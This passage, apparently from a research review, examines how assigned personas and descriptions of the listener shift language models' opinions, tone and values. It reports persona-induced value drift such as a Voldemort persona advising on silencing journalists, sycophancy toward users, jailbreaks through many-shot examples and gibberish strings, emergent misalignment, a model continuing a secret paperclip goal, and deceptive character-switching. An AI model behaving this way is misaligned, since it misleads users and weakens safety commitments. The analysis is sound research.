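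Bućan and colleagues also found that the seven models tended to change their answers to the same questions. Under the extreme authoritarian persona, the correlation between two models' shifts averaged 0.79. Shared training text could produce this overlap, as the training-data explanation predicts. But so could ordinary comprehension of the role, because anyone playing an authoritarian would change their answers to the questions about order and obedience.

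Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers as the extreme leftist persona than as the next milder one, which is harder to explain as simple obedience. Post-training may make models resist extreme prompts, although they hardly ever gave neutral answers. The quiz could also be responsible. A revolutionary might reject a proposal to regulate companies because it leaves them privately owned, and the quiz would count that as a right-wing answer. Bućan and colleagues leave the cause open.

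### Opinions the prompt never mentioned

The appendix to the same audit contains a better test of spillover. Bućan and colleagues wrote four more personas that combined an economic position with a view of government, such as "The Order-Bound Capitalist" for the authoritarian right. None of them mentioned progress or tradition, but each model's society score still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic scale. The authoritarian-right persona moved all seven models into the traditional half of the society scale. The other three, including the authoritarian left, kept all seven in the progressive half.

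The training-data explanation would predict this if people who defend both free markets and strong authority usually write as traditionalists too. The quiz may exaggerate the effect, though, because some of its questions count towards more than one scale, so an answer about government can move the society score by itself.

Models also matched some combinations of views less closely than others. When another set of personas specified both economic and social views, all seven models got 6 to 13 points closer to the progressive left and the traditional right than to the traditional left and the progressive right.

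In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer gap in eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used the Political Compass, an older quiz with economic and social scales, in 14 languages and many wordings. For each persona, they calculated the share of a model's preferred answers that pointed towards the persona's position. A model that ignored the content of the questions would score 50 per cent. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family.

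| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen3 32B, economic | Qwen3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84 | 94 | 79 | 89 |
| Libertarian right | 85 | 70 | 76 | 68 |
| Authoritarian left | 89 | 53 | 83 | 46 |
| Authoritarian right | 77 | 81 | 67 | 75 |

The authoritarian left is the exception among the personas. Excluding the smallest model, which scored 50 per cent with every persona, an average of 74 per cent of economic answers pointed left as requested, but only 48 per cent of social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction. Refusals do not explain this, since a search for refusal phrases flagged only 0.04 per cent of the models' written explanations on social questions. Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority in one explanation by appealing to socialist equality, and in another it rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation.

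The authoritarian-left persona did have some effect on social answers, but it is easy to miss because most of the models' default answers were not authoritarian. The figures that Debevc and colleagues give for the models' default lean imply that about 37 per cent of social answers were authoritarian without a persona. The authoritarian-left persona raised this to 48 per cent, which is about as large as its effect on economic answers, where the left-wing share rose from 62 to 74 per cent. The authoritarian-right persona raised the authoritarian share of social answers to 67 per cent, nearly three times the increase under the authoritarian-left persona.

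This counts against the simplest version of the idea that the model adopts a complete persona. If the description had made it adopt the persona of an authoritarian leftist, it should have taken on that person's views on punishment and obedience as well as their views on property. The model may instead have built the persona from parts, with "left" and "authoritarian" pushing the social answers in opposite directions. Or it may have adopted a different complete persona, such as a familiar kind of Western socialist who believes in rehabilitation. The training-data explanation would fit this possibility well if such socialists wrote much more of the training text than authoritarian leftists did. Debevc and colleagues did not measure that, and they also consider safety training a possible cause.

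The Political Compass may also be partly at fault. When Sakhawat and colleagues compared questionnaires, its social scale correlated at 0.72 with a measure of cultural progressivism but at only 0.03 with a measure of attitudes to authority. An authoritarian leftist could want a one-party state and still reject racial superiority, and the Political Compass would count the second answer as libertarian. Bućan and colleagues used a quiz that scores government and society separately. Four of the seven models did reach its authoritarian-left quarter when given an authoritarian-left persona, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their default positions whichever combination the persona specified.

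Personas also bring other stereotypes. Reusens and colleagues show the most detailed results for Qwen-2.5 32B, where right-wing and authoritarian personas were less agreeable than left-wing and libertarian ones. Of six occupations, only the economist was introverted. Where no stereotype applied, the models were usually cheerful, conscientious and agreeable. *The assistant in disguise* describes something similar in role-played characters, who kept their own identities but might repeatedly offer help or comfort the user. A persona therefore seems to combine what the prompt specifies, what people associate with that description, and what is left of the Assistant.

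A persona can affect a model's quiz answers and its other work to different degrees. When Debevc and colleagues had the same models decide whether texts were hate speech, personas that had moved quiz scores by several points on a 20-point scale had only modest effects. In a small test with 30 topics, the models judged whether a statement was favourable to its subject. Ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, and a centrist persona lowered it by about 3.

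### Voldemort's voice and Voldemort's values

A fictional villain's name is more useful than a political persona for testing whether values follow from an identity, because a political persona already includes many of the opinions being tested and the name includes none. In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released *Personascope*, a set of 30 tests for models that have taken on a persona. They used Lord Voldemort from the Harry Potter novels, Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a harmless comparison, Marie Curie.

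They created the personas in several ways. One was a two-sentence system prompt that named the character and instructed the model to answer everything in character. Another was to start the conversation with up to 32 biographical examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) to be Voldemort or Stalin. In one variant, they trained the model to speak as the character only when a tag was present.

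*Personascope* gives each version of a persona two scores, based on GPT-4.1's judgments of the model's answers. Adoption depth measures how fully the model identifies as the character, including whether it introduces itself by the character's name, whether it admits to being an AI, and whether it keeps up the identity when a user asks it to step out of character. Value drift measures how far the model's behaviour shifts towards harm, based on its refusals of harmful requests and its answers to moral questions and to others such as what it would do as ruler of the world. One part concerns knowledge instead, and checks whether the model, playing Voldemort, claims to know everything about Python after writing some code in it.

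The scores for Voldemort on GPT-4.1 varied widely with the method:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions identified themselves as Voldemort when asked. But when Berczi and colleagues asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the other three gave advice. A model's stated identity therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior.

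Persona depth also varied by model. With a system prompt, the Voldemort persona reached a depth of 0.96 in Llama 3.3 70B, where value drift was also high, but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude rarely refused questions about its identity. It mostly kept answering as the Assistant, which Berczi and colleagues attribute to Anthropic's character and safety training.

No combination of model, persona and method produced high drift without adoption. If this held generally, it would mean that a model's values change only when it starts to identify as someone else. However, every test involved trying to give the model a persona, so the study could hardly have found values that changed in some other way. The scoring may also contribute to the result, because the question about Python counts towards drift only if the model answers in the character's voice.

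The opposite pattern, adoption without drift, was common. The clearest example is Spiral, a mystical persona that some users had drawn out of GPT-4o. With a short seed prompt, the persona reached an adoption depth of 0.81, but the model still refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on two tests of its values. In one transcript, it refused a harmful request in Spiral's style, full of strange symbols.

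Thor, a self-described exposer of threats to the AI community, is a weaker example. It first appeared at the UK AI Security Institute, in models whose training had gone wrong. Berczi and colleagues revived it with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor every time but adopted little else of the persona. It soon went back to sounding like an assistant, its depth was only 0.51, and it refused all 40 harmful requests.

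The model adopted the Curie persona deeply with almost no drift, but it may still have taken on her values, because the drift score counts only changes towards harm. The score would have stayed near zero even if the model had become more devoted to science or less interested in money. A low drift score for a villain is also ambiguous, because post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests in any voice. Harmless questions about what Voldemort admires, or whom he would hire, might reveal values that safety training hides.

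### How much the name does

Much of the value drift under the Voldemort persona depended on a single clause telling GPT-4.1 to stay in character or answer as he would. Four prompts with such a clause produced drift between 0.56 and 0.66. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort.", drift fell to 0.18, though adoption depth still reached 0.85. A model told to answer every question as Voldemort is largely following instructions when it gives villainous advice, so the fairly small drift from the bare name is better evidence of spillover.

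Another experiment suggests that values can follow an identity without such a clause. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts from Hitler's biography in question-and-answer form. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler. Its alignment score, which measures how far its answers fit with good values, fell from about 92 to about 53 on unrelated questions. This spillover was much stronger than in the Voldemort experiment, where GPT-4.1 showed little drift after 32 examples. The experiments used different models and characters, and either could explain the difference. The character may matter because text about Hitler connects him with real political opinions, while text about Voldemort connects him mainly with magic and schoolchildren.

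A name may also change a model's behaviour only if the model has learned a separate character that goes with it. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a follow-up from July 2026, told other companies' models that they were Claude. Of two Chinese models, GLM switched to Claude's style and became less inclined to censor its answers, while Kimi changed neither its style nor its behaviour. The follow-up suggests that any Claude text in Kimi's training had merged into its default assistant, so Kimi had no separate Claude character to switch to. This fits the training-data explanation, but it is inferred from the models' behaviour, not from their training text.

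### How far to trust the scores

Most *Personascope* scores come from only eight answers per question. The four versions of Voldemort in the table had 32 answers each, and their scores stayed reasonably stable when the sample grew. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same depth scores and scored the drift from the system prompt at 0.58, compared with the first judge's 0.64.

Leading questions distorted some of the early results much more. The rate at which Voldemort defended his supposed knowledge in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers asked a more open question. The rate at which a fine-tuned model, asked to step out of character, described the Assistant as a subordinate fell from 0.80 to zero. The published scores use the open questions, but the size of these changes suggests that interviewers can introduce much of a persona through their questions.

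Some vivid transcripts are also weaker evidence than they seem. In one long conversation, a model playing Voldemort refused a request about dangerous chemicals early on and later gave advice about suppressing the press. Berczi and colleagues present this as the erosion of a moral boundary, but the requests were different, and the model might have answered the second one at the start.

### Prompts compared with training

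The most surprising result in *Personascope* is that two sentences in a prompt produced a deeper Voldemort persona than fine-tuning did. One sceptical reader of the post pointed to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which found prompts much less reliable under pressure.

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. They first trained each model to prefer in-character replies, written by a larger model, over its own ordinary ones. They then trained it on 12,000 texts it had written itself, in which it described its new character or talked with a copy of itself. To test how well the character persisted, they told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and had a classifier guess the character from each reply. Models given a character only through a system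 prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models stayed in character best on average.

The reader suggested that model size might explain the conflict, since larger models may be better at following system prompts. Maiya and colleagues' models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the Llama model in *Personascope* has 70 billion. This explanation is plausible but untested. *Personascope* compared prompting with fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1, and it included requests to step out of character, so its result isn't due to a lack of pressure to do so.

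The training also differed. Berczi and colleagues say they trained their tagged version on harmless facts, which would teach a model who Voldemort is but give it little practice at being him. Maiya and colleagues trained their models on in-character replies to many kinds of requests, and on texts in which the models reflected on themselves. After an opening reply from the original model, a fully trained Llama still continued in character, with a classifier score of 0.95 out of 1, while a version trained without the reflective texts scored 0.79. Prompting may therefore work better than narrow fine-tuning but worse than this fuller training.

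"Depth" also means different things in the two studies. A prompt that tells the model to answer all later questions in character gives it a reason to refuse when a user asks it to stop. The Voldemort prompt may score high partly because the model is obeying that instruction. Its obedience would end when the operator removed the prompt, while a trained character would remain.

Neither study shows that training is needed to change values. The classifier Maiya and colleagues used recognises speaking style, and their method often doesn't change the substance of an answer. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own voice. To settle the reader's objection, a researcher would need to give one large model the same character by prompt and by full character training, put both versions under the same pressure, and measure value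 drift as well as voice.

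## Describing the listener instead of the speaker

Political personas and the Voldemort prompts give a model an identity. A line such as "You are talking to a Christian" describes the listener instead. It should also change the answer if models adapt to an imagined audience as people do. This effect follows most directly from the sociolinguistic explanation, though a model trained to please people may also produce it by agreeing with whoever it thinks is asking.

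The first large comparison of the two kinds of prompt measured knowledge, not opinions. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions. They used 162 roles, such as lawyer and mother, to describe either the speaker ("You are a lawyer") or the listener ("You are talking to a lawyer"). Describing the listener gave higher accuracy than describing the speaker, a small but statistically significant difference. No role did significantly better than having no role at all. The study provides little evidence about audience design, because the right answer to a factual question is the same for every listener.

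Later studies of opinions found larger effects. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) gave commercial models political statements, preceded by "I am" or "You are" and the name of a German politician, such as the conservative Friedrich Merz. Both forms influenced the answers to a similar degree. The models partly adapted to the politician but kept their usual leaning. So describing the listener can work much like describing the speaker, at least when the listener is famous for their political views.

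### Who is asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) cited Bell's theory and changed only what the asker said about themselves. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differed most. With no description of the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77 per cent of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to 14–43 per cent. When the asker was described as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93 per cent. Describing the asker as an academic studying AI changed it by no more than five points, so the larger shifts were not caused simply by adding a description of the asker.

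In a follow-up with 30 of the most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel had the models begin by naming the answer that the asker wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one. When the models were asked separately who was probably asking the questions, their answer was nearly always a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already respond as if to a left-leaning academic, which would explain why describing the asker as progressive changes so little. That is plausible, but models that already give mostly left-leaning answers also have less room to move left.

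A model could also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole cause. Part of their argument is that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six models. This is not convincing, because models that all obeyed an instruction to sound Republican would end up in roughly the same place, so those that started further left would have moved further.

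The study of ideological mimicry by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues is less open to this objection, because its user biographies only describe the user. A typical biography begins "I am a Black man in my 40s" and then gives the man's education and whether he is liberal or conservative. A survey question follows, with no request to answer in any particular way. The 2,700 biographies combined ideology, race, gender, age and education. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions, including that answers would shift towards the views typical of the person described.

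The assistant's answers clearly changed only with the listener's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in six open-weight models, by 0.61 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 points in GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education each explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in every model. For instance, Qwen's answers to a 70-year-old were only 0.07 points more conservative than those to a 40-year-old.

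The near absence of these other effects is some evidence against audience design. All four attributes can be associated with political views, so a speaker who adapts to a kind of listener should make some use of them, as the speakers in Beebe's Thai study did with an interviewer's ethnicity. The models mostly responded to the one attribute that directly stated the user's politics. They may still have adapted their tone to the user's age or education, but multiple-choice answers can't show this.

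The two studies also differ on which listener changes the answers more. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative asker moved answers about eight times as far as a progressive one. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared each listener with a user with neutral politics, and found that calling the user liberal had the larger effect in six of the eight models they analysed. The difference may come from the questions, since Törnberg and Schimmel chose the most partisan ones. Either way, their eightfold ratio probably doesn't hold for these models in general.

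Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested questions that said nothing about the user. Swapping politically loaded terms moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and building one side's assumptions into the question moved them by 1.14. Both results matched the researchers' predictions. A model may well infer from such wording who is asking, but the wording can also change the question. "Russia's unprovoked invasion" and "Russia's special military operation" imply different things about who is to blame, which is relevant to whether Britain should send weapons.

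Part of the effect of the assumptions came from the models' tendency to agree with any statement. In about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, the open-weight models on average agreed with both sides' multiple-choice statements, and these cases accounted for 38 per cent of the measured gap. A further prediction, that effects would be larger in free text than in multiple choice, failed. Loaded terms had a larger effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, while assumptions had a larger effect in free text for eight.

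### System prompt or user's message

An operator can describe the listener in the system prompt, or users can describe themselves in a message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two placements in six commercial models. The researchers described the listener as a member of one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness, then had the model write 200 words about each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative each response was.

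The tone depended heavily on who was listening when the system prompt described the listener, but mainly on which group the model was describing when the user's message described the listener. In five of the six models, the gap between the most and least negative descriptions was wider with the system prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed the largest difference, told a nationalist that centrists "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand" and told a socialist that centrists protect an unequal status quo. When the same listeners introduced themselves in a message, both received nearly the same bland paragraph about people who draw ideas from left and right.

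The position of the user's description also affected decisions. Neumann and colleagues had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including one about organ transplants. When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro began "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants" and put the third patient ahead of the second. When the user wrote "I am" followed by the same description, it answered in formal English and kept the patients in their original order. The user wrote in dialect in neither case, so the model was imitating a stereotype of the listener.

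However, the comparison has a serious flaw. The user's message said only "I am" and the name of the group. The system prompt said "You are talking to" a member of the group, and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". Some models took this to mean they should answer as the listener, and began with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". The extra instruction could explain much of the difference that Neumann and colleagues attribute to position.

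Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, normally put a description of the user in the system prompt and the user's stated opinion in the message. In a small check on two models, they moved each to the other place, and both still had significant effects. A description of the listener therefore doesn't need to be in the system prompt to change the answer, although its position may still affect how much the answer changes.

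### Debates under observation

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* applies Bell's theory to listeners with no stated politics. In each of 100 debates, four copies of GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. The system prompt described who was observing in one of five ways, each used in 20 debates. The study measured message length, vocabulary range (the number of different words divided by the total number), and how much that range rose between the first and last rounds.

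| Description in the system prompt | Rise in vocabulary range | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers monitor and evaluate the debate | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Unnamed observers monitor and evaluate it | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system monitors and evaluates it | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody monitors it | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience but do not monitor it | 17.7% | 1,239 |

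The effect on vocabulary was modest (F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = .031). If the descriptions made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in a hundred. The descriptions account for roughly 11 per cent of the variation between debates, and only the first and last rows of the table differ significantly from each other. The effect on length was much clearer statistically (F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < .001), but the messages written for an audience were only about 3 per cent longer.

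The study reports a replication in which the averages for four of the descriptions were almost identical across two runs, and three matched to a tenth of a percentage point. Individual debates varied so much that two independent runs should typically differ by about two points, so such a close match is surprising and less reassuring than it seems.

Neither measure can show stance, because a debater can argue for or against machine consciousness with the same number of words and range of vocabulary. The study's other evidence suggests that stance didn't change. Emotional tone did not differ significantly between the five descriptions, and a close reading found the same philosophical positions throughout, though the study did not count how often each appeared. The presentation did differ. Debaters under observation used numbered lists and bold headings, while unobserved ones wrote flowing prose.

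The experiment is also a loose test of Bell's theory, because it doesn't measure how university researchers or auditing software talk. A wider vocabulary therefore can't be counted as a shift towards how either of them talks.

### Reporting an opinion or giving one

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) comes closer to measuring stance. Eight models answered 104 questions in five wordings, including one that asked what experts generally hold and one that asked for the model's personal position. Two judge models then labelled each sentence of an answer as either reporting facts and other people's views or expressing the speaker's own.

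All eight models expressed more views of their own when asked to. The share of such sentences rose by 9 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 55 in Gemma 3 27B. These increases mostly reflect the models following the instruction. Less obviously, asking a model to map the range of existing opinions suppressed its own views as much as asking about experts did. Liu and Ren conclude that the effect depends on whether the wording makes the model responsible for the position, or, in Goffman's terms, makes it the principal.

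First-person phrases were a poor guide to stance. Under a neutral wording, most models hardly ever wrote "I think" or anything similar, yet 27 to 48 per cent of the sentences counted expressed a view. The exact shares are uncertain because Liu and Ren sampled each answer only once and had no human labels to check their judges against.

Studies that describe the listener have difficulty separating views the model reports from views it commits to. Many of the answers that Neumann and colleagues collected opened with phrases such as "From a Socialist perspective". A model that tells a socialist what socialists think of centrists has not adopted that opinion, but a program that scores negative language would score the answer as if it had. Some of the apparent shift towards listeners may therefore be a report of their views, especially when the model leaves out the opening phrase.

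In another of Liu and Ren's wordings, the user says that the answer seems "fairly clear-cut" and asks whether the model agrees, without saying what the answer is. This elicited nearly as much stance as asking directly for the model's position, and more in several models. A model cannot flatter an opinion it hasn't been given, so a confident listener seems to make some models more likely to take a position. But the wording also asks them to agree or disagree, so compliance could account for much of the increase.

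### Flattery or audience design

A flatterer moves towards the listener's opinion. A speaker who designs talk for an audience moves towards the ways of speaking that suit a kind of person, which may include typical opinions. The two usually predict the same answer to a conservative's question about taxes, so most of the political results fit both. They make different predictions in less ordinary cases:

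| Case | Flattery | Audience design |
|---|---|---|
| The user states an opinion untypical of their group | The answer follows the opinion | The answer is at least partly drawn towards the group |
| The user has no known view on the question | No consistent change | A shift towards how such people usually talk |
| The model plays someone hostile to the user's group | The answer still moves towards the user | The answer may move away |
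| The user wants a text for absent readers who disagree with them | The text follows the user | The text follows the readers |

Fu and colleagues tested the first case. They wrote 450 news items that offered evidence for both the left and the right, and had 13 models comment on them. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine American political groups, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. Three judge models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

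The models that responded most to a user's group tended to respond least to a stated opinion (correlation −0.76), the opposite of what we would expect if one general tendency to please users caused both effects. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing groups, but moved slightly against users' stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's answers differed by only 4.6 points between groups and 10.3 between opinions. The exact correlation is uncertain with 13 models, but agreeing with what users say and adapting to who they are seem to be at least partly separate behaviors.

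When a prompt contained both the user's group and a stated opinion, most models followed the opinion. But Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved right by almost 7 points when a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, which simple agreement can't explain. Kimi also tended to move against stated opinions when the prompt contained no other information about the user, so part of its shift may reflect that tendency rather than the user's group. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the three judges, and the judges agreed with each other less on these answers than on others.

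A model that flatters users by guessing their opinions from group membership would produce many of the same results, because a group name such as "Committed Conservatives" makes the user's likely views obvious. But six of the 13 models moved less for the most conservative group, "Faith and Flag Conservatives", than for the milder "Committed Conservatives", which fits this explanation poorly. Fu and colleagues noticed that these six models tended to describe the more extreme group instead of writing from its point of view.

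The evidence on users with no known view is mixed. In the phone-case test by Ren and colleagues, a user's liking for risk could affect a choice the user had no preference about. That looks more like tailoring the answer to a kind of person than agreeing with an opinion. However, the biographies that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used had little effect unless they stated the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that describing the asker as a retiree moved answers to 30 highly partisan questions only about a fifteenth as far as describing them as a conservative Republican.

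Fu and colleagues also have some evidence on hostile speakers. They gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona of their own and then varied the user. The persona changed the model's stance but explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far information about the user moved the answer. The direction of the movement didn't depend much on the pairing of persona and user either. People sometimes move away from a hostile listener, as the Welsh speakers did when they broadened their accents. But models with a right-wing persona yielded to a left-wing user about as readily as models with any other persona. This suggests a general habit of accommodation, which fits flattery better than audience design. The test is a mild one, though, because the personas were not explicitly hostile to the user.

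None of these studies tested readers who are absent from the conversation, which would be the most informative case. In such a test, a user who states left-wing views could ask for a short explanation of a new tax for a magazine read by conservative retirees. The user should ask only for an explanation, because if they asked the assistant to persuade the readers, any shift would be obedience. If the text moved towards the readers' views, and also used phrases and raised subjects typical of such magazines, agreement with the user could not be the cause.

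## The same models before and after post-training

The studies of assigned personas and described listeners used post-trained models, so a learned habit of pleasing people could explain part of the models' behavior. Base models have had no such training. If a description shifts their answers, the shift must come from associations they learned from ordinary text.

According to the training-data explanation, a framing instruction works as evidence about who is speaking. "You tell it like it is" describes only a manner of speaking, but some kinds of speakers are much more likely than others to be described that way, so the model continues the text as one of them would.

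### A cast of possible speakers

Versions of this idea appeared several years before the persona selection model. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model begins with no single set of beliefs, because its training text comes from people who disagree. But each document is mostly coherent, so its opening lines narrow down what the author believes, wants and intends. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions who answers without having chosen an object. Each answer has to fit the earlier ones and rules out more objects. Similarly, the conversation gradually rules out roles for the chatbot, so it need not settle on one.

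*PICLe* (2024) gives the idea as a formula, in which a model's output is a weighted mixture of what different personas would write. For a framing instruction, it becomes:

P(answer | question, frame) = sum over characters k of P(answer | question, k) × P(k | frame)

Here P(answer | question, k) is the probability that character k would give that answer, and P(k | frame) is the probability that k is speaking, given the framing line. P(k | frame) equals the probability of k before the line, multiplied by the probability that such a line would accompany k, then rescaled so that the probabilities for all characters add up to 1.

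Suppose that only three characters are possible and the line is "You tell it like it is". All the numbers are invented.

| Character | Weight before the line | Chance of the line, given the character | Weight after the line | Chance of disparaging the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Contrarian | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Troll | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

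The multiplication gives 0.018 for the assistant, 0.032 for the contrarian and 0.010 for the troll. Dividing each by their total, 0.060, gives the weights after the line. Before the line, the chance of a remark against the press is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.70, or 8 per cent. With the new weights, it is about 44 per cent. The line never mentioned the press, and the chance rose only because the characters' weights changed, not their opinions.

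A developer could reduce this spillover by giving the assistant character more weight from the start. With starting weights of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, the same line raises the chance of such a remark from about 3 per cent to only 12 per cent. A developer could also make the line weaker evidence against the assistant character, for example by training on many dialogues in which an operator asks for bluntness and the assistant gives blunt but fair answers. If the chance of the line given the assistant character rose from 0.02 to 0.20, the chance of such a remark after the line would be about 13 per cent, even with the original weights.

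The model's own answers are also evidence of which persona is speaking, so a persona can persist after its prompt is gone. If the first reply disparages the press, the contrarian and troll personas become more likely, and the chance that the next reply also disparages the press rises from 44 to 62 per cent. If the first reply does not disparage the press, the chance falls to 30 per cent.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a pattern that looks like this kind of updating. A model wrote text in three roles, and the researchers measured how improbable each token was for the same model under a generic assistant prompt. The opening tokens were much more improbable under the generic prompt than under the role's own prompt, but the gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The paper cautiously interprets this as the model moving away from the Assistant as evidence for the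 role builds up. However, a model that picked up the vocabulary and rhythm of the preceding sentences, without representing a speaker, would also assign higher probability to the later tokens.

The formula also predicts how individual answers should vary. If the model is choosing among characters, repeated fresh conversations should produce two distinct kinds of answer, some typical of the assistant and some openly hostile to the press. If every answer instead became slightly more hostile, the model would be blending traits, which better fits the mechanistic explanation's overlapping directions. A researcher would have to look at the spread of individual answers to tell these apart, because both could produce the same average.

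The formula also leaves out obedience. It assumes each character gives the same answers with or without the line, so it can't represent an assistant that speaks more bluntly because the operator asked it to. It is best understood as a model of spillover alone. *R$^2$A* (2026) uses nearly the same formula but names its two parts, persona selection and persona realization, the second of which a model may do badly even when it has selected the right character.

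### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply this reasoning to training as well as to prompts. In their persona selection model, pre-training supplies the characters and their initial weights. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant, and shifts weight toward versions of it that would have given the desired reply. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so text in the prompt can shift the weights again. For example, some users get a model to answer harmful requests by first showing it many examples of an Assistant that complies. Marks and colleagues interpret these examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. They similarly explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model malicious more generally.

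Part of their evidence is behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have taught. They began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a fragment about taking care not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. This comes close to a framing effect, because the fragment mentioned only secrecy and the model filled in what a secretive AI in a story would want. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

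Some behaviour fits the theory badly. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a strange mistake for a character who is otherwise good at mathematics. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded "yes" in its reasoning, answered "no", then apologised and changed its answer to "yes". Automated searches have also found strings of near-gibberish that can make a model comply with harmful requests, although nothing in the strings suggests a compliant speaker.

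Marks and colleagues argue that in such cases the model is still simulating the Assistant, but poorly. An author who doesn't know a fact will write characters who get it wrong, and a drunk author will write characters who behave oddly. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but the theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can attribute any inhuman behaviour to poor execution. If "please be concise" had a side effect that no concise person would show, they could dismiss it the same way.

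It is an open question how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters. Between these extremes, post-training may add a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user even though neither character lies.

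This kind of switch would matter for framing instructions because post-training could teach a model to answer requests for bluntness as whichever character the developer rewarded, regardless of what kind of person is blunt in ordinary text. The training-data explanation would then explain which characters the model can play, but not why a request for bluntness produces a particular one.

Some evidence suggests that post-training changes more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the Assistant's task, with heads for a harmless problem about dice and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances across variants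 of this test. Even when predicting the user's words, the post-trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer.

### Seven pairs of models

The most direct test of the training-data explanation compares base models with their post-trained versions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues made this comparison in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (September 2026), using seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They described the speaker with one short statement at a time, such as "You accept moderate risk" or "You use social media daily". The statements covered 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and hobbies. The model then chose between two options, A and B, on a matter of opinion, a decision or a judgment of someone's behaviour. One decision was between joining a neighbourhood clean-up and visiting an exhibition.

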